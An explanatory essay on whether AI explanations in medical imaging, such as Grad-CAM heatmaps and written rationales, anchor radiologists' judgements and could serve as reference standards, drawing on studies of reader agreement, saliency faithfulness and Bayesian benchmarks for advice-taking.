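# Do AI explanations anchor expert judgement, and can they serve as reference standards?

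## Expert disagreement, AI explanations and the question they raise

Medical AI systems often give clinicians an explanation along with a prediction. An explanation here is anything on the screen, besides the answer, that is meant to show why the system gave that answer, such as a coloured overlay on a scan, a box round a suspicious spot, a set of similar past cases or a few sentences of reasoning. Developers have hoped that explanations would help experts judge the system's advice and disagree less with one another. Explanations may also shift experts' judgement towards whatever the system marked. This matters beyond the single patient because hospitals and developers score later readers and systems against labels, many of which come from expert judgements.

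In a simple case from breast screening, a radiologist opens a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, from a woman without symptoms. The software has put the examination in a low-suspicion category and overlaid a heatmap (a saliency map) whose warmest colours sit on a small mass. The radiologist has noticed that the edge of the mass is not quite smooth. A few faint lines seem to radiate from it, which can be a sign of cancer. The radiologist must decide whether to recall the woman for further tests or return her to routine screening. The heatmap indicates that the mass weighed heavily in the software's output, but not whether the low-suspicion category is right.

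### Why experts disagree about the same image

Radiologists can disagree about the same mammogram even when no AI is involved. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) compared recall decisions for 401,682 women in the English NHS screening programme. Two readers examined each mammogram without knowing each other's decision. Among the 86,287 women at their first screening, the two readers made the same decision in 93.6% of cases, a measure called observer agreement. Most of that agreement comes from easy cases, since the great majority of women show nothing that calls for recall. At least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 of these women, and both wanted to recall 5,179 of them, fewer than half.

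Researchers often correct agreement for chance with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the first-screening data, the two readers recalled 9.6% and 8.9% of women. Readers who recalled at those rates at random would still agree about 83% of the time, nearly always on not recalling. With observed agreement of 93.6%, kappa is therefore (0.936 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833), or 0.62. The correction for chance can mislead when one answer is rare. At first screening, readers agreed less often about women who had cancer than about women who did not (89.8% against 93.6%), yet kappa was higher for the women with cancer (0.79 against 0.59). Quinn and colleagues conclude that Cohen's kappa, the usual version, is unsuitable for screening.

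Readers disagree for several reasons. Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, separates perceptual errors, in which a tired or interrupted reader never notices the finding, from cognitive errors, in which the reader notices it but misinterprets it. Readers also differ in how much doubt they will tolerate before recalling a woman. Quinn and colleagues found lower agreement when one or both readers had a high recall rate, apparently because the extra women each reader recalls are different. Agreement was higher at later screenings (97.2%), where readers had earlier mammograms for comparison. An AI explanation is unlikely to address all these sources of disagreement equally. A heatmap can direct attention to a mass that a reader missed, but it gives little help in interpreting a ragged edge and none in deciding how much suspicion justifies a recall.

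Disagreement can also be useful, because it prompts another look at a case. In the NHS programme, a case goes to arbitration when one reader recommends recall and the other does not. Across first and later screenings, this happened to 680 women who were diagnosed with cancer then or by the end of the next screening round, about one in ten of all women with such a diagnosis. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time.

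Deciding which reader was right requires a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct when readers or models are scored. Drukker, Chen and colleagues define it in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (2023) as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, or how far it extends. They prefer the term to "ground truth" because nothing so absolute exists in practice. Annotators' training and habits affect how they label images, and even the layout of the labelling software can influence them. Standards usually form a hierarchy, with expensive, accurate methods at the top and cheaper, less accurate ones below. A biopsy result ranks above one radiologist's opinion, though only patients already suspected of having the disease will have had a biopsy. Standards that look like plain facts can also contain judgements. Drukker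 and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts admission to intensive care. If the hospital's admission decisions are biased, the admission records used as the standard will be biased too, and the model will learn that bias.

### What clinicians see besides the answer

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. In 37 of them, the explanation assigned importance to parts of the input, usually as a coloured overlay, or heatmap. The most common single method, used in 20 studies, was Grad-CAM, which computes the overlay from the last convolutional layer of an image network.

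A bounding box is a cruder mark, usually a rectangle, round a region the system flags as suspicious. For software whose task is to find lesions, the box is strictly speaking the answer, but it serves as an explanation when it accompanies a verdict on the whole examination. In MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening that Conti describes, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious regions. Readers looked at the images first without the marks and then with them.

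Some systems explain by example. They may retrieve earlier images that resemble the patient's, or compare parts of the scan with typical instances of a disease. A counterfactual explanation shows the patient's own image, minimally altered so that the prediction changes. Eleven of the 51 studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues used examples. Examples require more work from the reader than a heatmap does, because the reader has to look at both scans to be persuaded that they are alike.

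A confidence figure, such as "92% benign", is an explanation only in a loose sense, because it shows how strongly the model favours its answer but not why. Drukker and colleagues note that very few models in clinical use provide uncertainty estimates, and that a model can in any case be "confidently wrong".

Written rationales are the newest kind of AI explanation. A language model might write that a mass has a smooth margin and no suspicious calcifications and is therefore probably benign. None of the 33 methods that Ud Din and colleagues catalogued produces free prose (the nearest are if-then rules), so the older evidence on explanations barely covers written rationales. The difference probably matters, because a heatmap shows the reader where to look, whereas a rationale also names the features and draws a conclusion from them.

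### Two hopes and a worry

The argument for showing explanations is that they let radiologists check the AI's output. A radiologist given only a category can only believe it or not, but one who also sees a heatmap can check the category against the anatomy. If the heatmap highlights a surgical clip or the corner of the film, the radiologist has a reason to discount the output, and if it highlights a mass they had passed over, they have a reason to look again. Radiologists who check in this way should catch more of the AI's mistakes. They should also agree with each other more, because the heatmap draws them to the same part of the image. Conti expects explainable AI to let radiologists follow the algorithm's reasoning, and lists less variability between observers among the promised benefits of AI. The argument holds only if the heatmap shows what actually drove the output, and if radiologists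 can tell a good reason from a bad one and take the trouble to check.

Using the AI's marks as an objective standard to settle disagreements between experts is more ambitious, and consistency alone does not justify it, because a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer. A fixed model will ordinarily give the same image the same category and map every time, whereas the NHS data came from 192 readers with different thresholds. Quinn and colleagues also remark that AI lacks the variability of radiologists.

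The worry about both hopes is that readers converge on the marks whether or not the marks are right. Conti illustrates this with two imagined cases. In one, much like the reading above, the software highlights a lesion and gives it a low malignancy score. The radiologist drops an earlier concern about faint radiating lines, and a biopsy later finds invasive cancer. This is anchoring, in which a judgement stays closer to a value or mark seen earlier than that information warrants. How much it warrants depends on how reliable the software is, so a shift towards the machine is not by itself a fault. In the other case, the software marks nothing, and the radiologist signs the report quickly in a busy session and misses a small mass. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong output because it came from the machine, or missing something because the machine failed to flag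 it. A third term, over-reliance, means accepting AI advice when it is wrong.

If two radiologists see the same misleading heatmap, they may make the same mistake. Their agreement then goes up, and the case doesn't go to arbitration as it would have if they had disagreed.

Only six studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI output. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found protection used designs made for that purpose, which either slowed the reader down or presented contrasting explanations. In one of the unfavourable studies, clinicians agreed with the AI on 86% of the cases it had misclassified. The reviewed studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Of the 33 studies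 that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported that explanations raised it, and 23 of 34 reported better diagnostic decisions. The favourable results on trust are poor evidence of safety, since a reader who trusts a wrong answer more is worse off, but none of these findings show that ordinary heatmaps are dangerous.

Regulators have addressed both the value of explanations and the risk of over-reliance. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on that exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), treats explanation as a safeguard. The full text, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, recommends plain-language information on the algorithm,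 its data and its validation, and warns that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent. Software that analyses medical images, such as a mammography tool, cannot use the exemption, however good its explanations. In the EU, the AI Act's article on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*, explicitly names automation bias. It requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of this bias and to interpret the output correctly. These duties were postponed in July 2026 and do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety law. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that medical devices that need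 third-party assessment belong to the second group. Even the later date is uncertain for them, because a Commission proposal of December 2025, which the law firm Hogan Lovells has analysed, would remove medical devices from nearly all of the Act.

### Three senses of "reference standard"

People who call AI output a reference standard may mean different things. Most literally, they mean that a saliency heatmap shows where disease truly lies, so a trainee's outline of a tumour would count as correct if it covered the highlighted region. But a heatmap shows what influenced the model, and a model can reach the right answer from the wrong part of the image. Drukker and colleagues mention a model that learns to recognise breathing tubes instead of the lung changes of COVID-19. A perfectly faithful heatmap from such a model would highlight the tube.

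The phrase may also refer to expert labels that began as AI proposals. A model draws an outline or suggests a category (a pre-annotation), and an expert accepts or corrects it. This saves a good deal of labour, but how independent the label is depends on how the work was arranged. Drukker and colleagues imagine a developer who shows an expert two regions of a lung scan and asks which is more likely to be diseased. The interface always puts the region with the higher machine score on the right. The expert will probably notice this and may start to favour the right-hand side without meaning to. A new model trained on those answers would partly learn the old model's scores. For testing, Drukker and colleagues advise using annotators other than those who labelled the training data.

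Finally, evaluators can score a new model or a human reader by agreement with such labels. This gives credit for repeating any errors left in the labels. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and the experts who review its proposals correct four of the errors and leave six. The model scores 96% against the resulting labels, although its true accuracy is 90%. A radiologist who judged all 100 cases correctly would score 94%, below the model.

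## What a heatmap shows and how often it marks the right place

The radiologist in the opening example saw warm colours on a small mass, next to a low-suspicion category. The meaning of those colours depends on how the software computed them. Grad-CAM, the most common method, derives the map from a classifier that has already been trained. That classifier was trained only on which label each image carries, without being shown where the disease is.

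### How Grad-CAM produces a map

A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids called channels, each of which responds to a particular pattern. The numbers in a channel, called activations, are high where its pattern is present. The network combines the activations into a score for each possible answer, such as "pneumonia". The method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) works backwards from one of these scores.

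The software picks one class and computes the gradient of its score y with respect to every activation, which is how much the score would change if that activation rose slightly. It averages the gradients across each channel to give the channel a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at grid position (i, j), and the sum runs over all Z positions. The software then adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

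L(i, j) = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

This time the sum runs over the channels. Finally, the software enlarges the grid L to the size of the image and colours it in.

Suppose there are only two channels, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. Over a mass, their activations are 4 and 1, so the weighted sum is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 and the map is warm there. Over a corner of the film, the activations are 1 and 5, so the weighted sum is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which the method sets to zero.

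The heatmap is coarse because the grid is small, and its edges look smooth on screen because it has been enlarged. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) uses a 7 × 7 grid, so each value covers a block 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. One of the chest X-ray classifiers in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) has a 10 × 10 grid. On a film about 35 cm wide, each position in that grid covers about 3.5 cm, which is wider than any lung nodule (by definition 3 cm at most).

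Grad-CAM also explains one class at a time and leaves out the evidence against it. If the software drew the low-suspicion mammogram's map for "cancer", the warm colours mean that the mass raised the cancer score, though not enough to change the category. If it drew the map for "no cancer", the same colours mean that the mass raised the "no cancer" score. A radiologist who does not know which class the map explains could read the colours as evidence for or against cancer.

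Averaging the gradients can distort the map too. A channel may raise the score in one part of the image and not in another, but Grad-CAM gives it the same weight everywhere. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) includes CT scans on which Grad-CAM creates the false impression that the model focused on the wrong organ. Some networks don't have this problem, including the classifier with the 10 × 10 grid, where the gradient is the same at every position of a channel and averaging loses no information.

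### Whether the map follows the model

A heatmap is faithful if it shows what drove the model's output. Whether it marks the disease is a separate question. For the COVID-19 model that had learned to recognise breathing tubes, a heatmap centred on the diseased lung would mark the disease but be unfaithful.

The classic tests of faithfulness come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output end back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the learned behaviour should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from two related methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same in every network and dataset tested. The second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network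 can memorise but cannot use to classify new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. Its maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends partly on the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. The paper keeps the principle that a map which does not depend on the model cannot explain it.

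A map can pass these tests, and so depend on the model, without ranking the parts of the image correctly. A more direct check is to cover part of the image and measure how much the class score changes. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) did this for each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn, filling the cell with the image's average grey, and compared the results with the Grad-CAM map. The rank correlation was 0.20 for one common network and 0.14 for another, close to what an earlier study had found. The covering test is also an imperfect measure of influence, because radiographs don't normally contain grey squares. Still, correlations this low mean that the hottest area on the map is often not the one that would change the score most if covered.

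People may also misread a map. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs with captions printed on them and established separately whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers who were shown saliency maps identified the more important element 52% of the time, where chance was 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. These were lay people looking at everyday photographs, and neither of the two map types was Grad-CAM, so radiologists might do better.

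### Whether the map lies on the disease

A common measure of location is the hit rate, the share of findings for which the hottest point of the map falls inside an expert's outline. The benchmark for chest X-rays comes from a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, which compared seven widely used saliency methods with human experts on ten common conditions, according to Harvard Medical School. Some radiologists outlined the findings, and others marked them independently to provide a human baseline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did worse than the radiologists, and the gap was widest for small findings and complicated shapes. The model detected support devices, such as tubes and lines, almost perfectly, but its maps were among the worst at locating them. A low hit rate could mean either that the map misrepresented the model or that the model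 relied on the wrong area.

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues reused these radiologists' outlines and also tested whether heatmaps help to identify wrong outputs, which is a more practical question. They trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a newer design), on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both there, at Stanford Hospital and at a third site made up of two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, covering up to twelve possible findings on each of 25,554 radiographs.

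On 520 findings from Stanford, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline for 88.8%. The figures varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart, which is a large target in the middle of the chest, 96% of the time on NIH images, but hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time on images from Hanoi.

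Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were false alarms. For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest rather than the shoulders, the background or the edge of the film. They then tested how well this concentration separated correct flags from wrong ones, measured as the probability that a correct flag scores higher than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For comparison, they did the same with the model's confidence, meaning how far its output lay above the threshold for raising a flag. The results for the convolutional network were as follows.

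| Site | Heat concentration alone | Confidence alone | Change when heat concentration joins a confidence-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The transformer gained at most 0.005. When Chapagai and colleagues set up the detector at the NIH and then moved it, they could rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The map made the detector worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated heat had been slightly more likely to be wrong at a given level of confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentrated heat as a sign of error, but in Hanoi it was associated with correct flags. Much of this reversal probably reflects the different mix of findings at the two sites, but a hospital installing the software would not know that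 mix in advance.

How the map is built helps explain why it adds so little. In this convolutional network, the map's values before ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore shows how the evidence behind the score is distributed across the image, and it cannot serve as an independent check on that score. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which is usually in the chest, as it is when the alarm is correct.

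The result was different for findings that the model did not flag. The convolutional network's maps were more concentrated for missed disease than for true negatives. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which strong evidence fell just short of the threshold. A sharp hot spot on a low-suspicion mammogram may therefore be a reason for more suspicion. However, the model's confidence already captured most of this signal, and the map appreciably improved the detection of missed findings only after the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from the new hospital.

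Heat concentration is a crude measure because it credits a map for heat anywhere in the chest, whereas a radiologist would look for heat on the particular abnormality. The researchers also did not show the maps to any readers. The result therefore does not prove that radiologists cannot catch errors with heatmaps. But wrong flags usually came with maps as plausible as those of correct flags, which removes one simple reason for thinking that radiologists can.

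### Comparisons with radiologists' gaze and outlines

Another way to judge a heatmap is to compare it with where radiologists look. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used eye-tracking recordings of five radiologists reading the same 91 chest X-rays. On a simple correlation with the other radiologists' gaze, one radiologist's gaze scored 0.632 and the best Grad-CAM map scored 0.437. An outline of the lung region, which contained no information about disease, scored 0.637. Radiologists look mostly at the middle of the chest, so almost any shape placed there will match their gaze.

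After the researchers corrected for this shared habit, the best Grad-CAM map scored 0.029 and a colleague 0.028, which they describe as comparable to agreement between observers. But both scores are barely above 0, the score for a random map. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is random, colleagues scored higher, 0.558 to 0.529. Gaze is also an awkward standard for an explanation, because radiologists look at healthy areas to rule out disease.

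Comparing a heatmap with an expert's outline is a stricter test. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for a group of inherited muscle diseases. It separated affected from healthy MRI images with an area under the curve of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. A senior radiologist outlined the abnormal muscle in five images. On average, about 30% of the heatmap's weight fell inside that outline, ranging from 6% on one image to 80% on another. When seven other radiologists outlined the same images, between 48% and 97% of the area they marked fell inside the senior radiologist's outline. The heatmap did better on a second measure, which compares its most highlighted pixels with the full abnormal area, scoring higher than five of the seven radiologists.

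Five images are too few for a precise estimate, and the map came from a learned attention mechanism, not plain Grad-CAM. But the map also did poorly on faithfulness. Blurring the most highlighted areas first lowered the model's confidence barely more than blurring the least highlighted areas first, with a mean difference of 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also stress that a mismatch with a radiologist's outline does not by itself make a map unfaithful, because a model may rely on different features from the ones doctors use.

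### Scoring a heatmap as another reader

Some researchers report how well heatmaps agree with clinicians. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) took 100 melanomas that a classifier had identified correctly. Two dermatologists graded the asymmetry and border of each lesion from 0 to 2, graded the map in a similar way, and judged how well the map's warm areas matched the lesion's abnormal colours. Agreement for Grad-CAM was 93.6%, made up of 40% full agreement and 53.6% partial agreement, meaning grades one point apart. On a three-point scale, a map graded 1 every time could never do worse than partial agreement. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues suspect that some of the matches are coincidental. LIME, a method that divides the image into patches, almost never produces symmetrical maps, and melanomas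 are often asymmetrical too. Because the classifier was right in every case, the study cannot show whether the maps would have looked different when it was wrong.

Radiologists often disagree on whether breast density on a mammogram falls in category B (scattered dense tissue) or the neighbouring category C (heterogeneously dense). Triqui and Kaid-Slimane (2026), in *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment*, trained a network to separate the two. Two radiologists, one of them a co-author, rated Grad-CAM maps for 100 test cases. By consensus, they judged 54 maps fully aligned with the relevant tissue, 31 partially aligned and 15 misaligned. The paper reports a kappa of 0.82 between the two radiologists and a weighted kappa (which counts near misses as less serious than large disagreements) of 0.85 between the "model" and their consensus. Its discussion compares the 0.85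 with published agreement between radiologists on breast density and calls it comparable to expert level.

Kappa requires two sets of ratings of the same cases on the same scale. The 0.82 meets this condition and shows that the two radiologists largely agreed on which maps looked right. For the 0.85, it is unclear what the second set of ratings could be. The radiologists rated how well each map was aligned, but Triqui and Kaid-Slimane describe no procedure for turning the map itself into a rating to compare with theirs. The paper reports 87% exact agreement alongside the 0.85, the same as the classifier's accuracy, but the 0.85 does not fit agreement on density either. With two categories of nearly equal size, chance agreement is about 50%, so 87% agreement corresponds to a kappa of (0.87 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.74.

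Even a properly calculated 0.85 would be little evidence that the density category was right. Both categories contain dense tissue, and the radiologist has to decide how much there is and how it is distributed, so a map that highlights the dense tissue is equally compatible with either answer. The paper lists ten wrong predictions, nine of them marked "Full" in a column headed "Agreement". The paper doesn't define this column, but if it refers to the alignment of the map, nine of the maps looked entirely appropriate even though the predictions were wrong.

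In a sounder comparison, radiologists would outline the relevant area before seeing any heatmap, and researchers would decide in advance how to convert the heatmap into an outline. They would then compare the overlap between the heatmap's outline and a radiologist's with the overlap between two radiologists' outlines. This would fairly measure how well the heatmap marks the right place, but diagnostic accuracy would still need a separate test. The chest X-ray benchmark came close to this design.

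### The heatmap as a reference standard

According to the Stanford findings, a trainee who took the hottest point on the better model's heatmap as the true site of disease would have marked the wrong place more than 40% of the time.

Heatmaps might have a more modest use as a warning. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues suggest that heat on a clinically irrelevant area could signal a prediction to ignore. This warning would seldom have appeared in the data from Chapagai and colleagues, where fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags came with heat less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be. Roughly half or more of the network's flags were wrong, so even if all of those heatmaps had belonged to wrong flags, they would have exposed at most about 6% of the wrong flags.

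Better maps would make the alarm more useful, but they still could not serve as a reference standard. Even if a map showed exactly what influenced the model's score, the model may be wrong. Marking a lesion's location perfectly also doesn't show whether it is benign or malignant. Two radiologists who disagree about recalling the woman in the opening example may both be looking at the same mass. They disagree about the faint lines around its edge, and a highlighted patch several times wider than those lines cannot settle the question.

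## How to tell anchoring from sensible use of advice

A heatmap that cannot settle a disagreement between two radiologists may still change what both of them think. Whether that change is anchoring depends on how informative the AI's output was. The best-known anchoring experiment used a number that carried no information, so any influence it had on people's estimates could only be an error. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants, who said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then gave their own estimates. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the number 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

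People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. A radiologist's first impression could have the same effect, making the radiologist adjust too little toward the AI's advice.

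Unlike the wheel, a diagnostic AI is right more often than chance, so movement towards it is not a bias in itself.

### Collins's criticism

In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), Jason Collins makes this objection to two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI's predictions. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose the training examples to match. In the first experiment, they then reversed eight of the 36 test predictions, which lowered the AI's accuracy to 58%. In the second, they used a deliberately weakened AI that was right about 60% of the time. When this AI was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who had no AI, and the researchers took this as evidence of harm from anchoring bias.

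Collins replies that the workers could have avoided this loss only by ignoring the AI on those cases, which would have been unreasonable given what they had been told. When the AI was right, workers who saw its predictions did much better than those who did not. Conditions that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The experiments also could not show whether workers who agreed with the AI had started from its answer and adjusted too little, or had accepted its answer because they saw no clear reason not to.

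A missed cancer harms the patient just as much when the radiologist used the AI's advice sensibly as when the radiologist anchored on it, but the distinction affects how to prevent the error. Radiologists who give the AI the weight its advertised accuracy deserves need better information about its accuracy, while those who give it too much weight even when they know its accuracy need a different remedy, such as a change to the display or the order of reading.

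*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call participants biased only if they gave them enough information for an ideal reasoner to find the best response. Participants need to know how common the condition is, how the AI's output relates to the truth and how the researchers will score their answers. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one experimental condition. Radiologists know roughly how common cancer is in their own clinics, but the proportion of cancer cases in a reader study may be far higher. Unless the researchers tell them the proportion, radiologists cannot work out how far to trust a positive call from the AI.

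Even an ideal reader will sometimes accept wrong advice, so over-reliance does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. To show bias, a study needs a benchmark for how much the advice should have changed the reader's judgement.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule provides that benchmark. It works with odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a positive call if diseased / chance of a positive call if healthy)

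A radiologist can move a long way towards an AI's answer without any bias. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of disease, so the odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. An AI that is right 73% of the time, on diseased and healthy cases alike, then makes a positive call. That call is 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, times as likely if the patient has the disease as if the patient does not. The new odds are 0.67 × 2.7 = 1.8, so she should now put the chance of disease at about 64%.

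The calculation also works in reverse, giving the AI accuracy that would justify a radiologist's change in confidence. A radiologist who moves from 40% to 83% has raised the odds from 0.67 to 4.9, a factor of 7.3. That would be the right response to an AI with an accuracy of 7.3/8.3, or about 88%, so the radiologist has treated a 73% accurate AI as if it were 88% accurate. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a five-option version of this method in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* to measure how much medical students overtrusted advice that came with an explanation.

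The 64% figure assumes that the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, given the patient's true condition. In practice, both rely on the same image. If the AI called the image positive because of the same shadow that had already brought the radiologist to 40%, its call adds little, and the right estimate is closer to 40%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives how the AI's capability and this overlap together determine whether assistance helps or harms.

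Overlap caused problems in an experiment with 227 radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probability of disease. Judged against a panel of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers used the radiologists who had read the same cases both ways to estimate how much weight they gave each source of evidence, on a scale where 1 is the correct weight. They gave the AI's evidence 0.26 and their own 0.88. With those weights, the radiologist in the worked case would stop at about 48%.

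Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and reserve "automation bias" for giving the AI's evidence more weight than one's own. Neglect alone would have made the AI less useful but not harmful. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own estimates on average, although by the benchmark they should have lowered them. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight and still be misled by it.

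Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that there is no single correct benchmark when people don't know how accurate the AI is. They asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, then showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise. Half the participants learned the AI's accuracy, including that it recommended "over 21" for 83% of people over 21 and about 30% of people under 21. Both halves revised similarly. When the AI recommended "over 21", people who had given that answer a probability of 10% or less moved from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. Based on the stated accuracy, even someone who started at 10% should have moved only to about 24%. People who started between 40% and 50% moved up by only 8 points, when they should have moved up by about 24 points.

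The same participants thus moved too far from extreme beliefs and not far enough from moderate ones, so a single average would hide both errors. But the large moves may be partly sensible, because participants' first judgements were right only 62% of the time, and someone who says 2.5% may have good reason to doubt that figure.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists usually measure movement with a simpler statistic. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes weight of advice as the most common measure in experiments where people make a numerical estimate, receive advice and then revise:

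weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a radiologist measures a nodule at 10 mm, the AI measures it at 20 mm and the radiologist settles on 14 mm, the radiologist has moved 4 mm across a 10 mm difference, so the weight given to the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the radiologist ignored the advice, and 1 means the radiologist adopted it. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, and gave advice less weight the further it was from their initial opinion.

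The statistic measures how much the AI influenced the reader, not whether that influence was a mistake. A weight of 0.4 is too low if the AI measures nodules far more precisely than the radiologist does, and too high if it measures them badly. An average of 0.4 could also mean that every reader moved 40% of the way towards the AI's measurement, or that four readers in ten copied it and the rest ignored it.

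It is even less suitable for a call such as "positive", which is not a number on the reader's scale. A researcher might count the call as 100%, but then the correct weight depends on where the reader started, even if the AI's accuracy stays the same. The figures below are for the 73% accurate AI, with independent evidence.

| Initial probability | Benchmark after a positive call | Correct weight of advice |
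|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 0.15 |
| 40% | 64% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 92% | 0.58 |

The statistic also breaks down when the reader and the AI nearly agree. Suppose disease and health are equally likely at first, and a radiologist and an AI with independent evidence estimate the probability of disease at 70% and 72%. Together their evidence supports about 86%. A radiologist who correctly revised the estimate to 86% would have a weight of nearly 8. If both estimates had been 70%, the formula would divide by zero.

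### How an explanation could shift a judgement

An explanation can influence where a radiologist looks. A box round an overlooked mass draws attention to it, which helps if the mass matters. But the box may also lead the radiologist to spend less time on the rest of the breast and miss a second lesion. Eye-tracking in mammography gives some evidence of reduced search.

The AI's description can also change how an ambiguous feature looks. A radiologist who is unsure about faint lines at the edge of a mass may, after reading "smooth margin", see them as overlapping normal tissue. Tversky and Kahneman describe a related effect called illusory correlation, in which untrained people judging patients' drawings saw a link between suspiciousness and oddly drawn eyes, and kept seeing such links even when the data showed the opposite. Because that work involved lay people and drawings, the parallel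 with radiology is only suggestive. If the parallel holds, the radiologist counts the AI's opinion twice, once as advice and again as something that now seems visible in the image.

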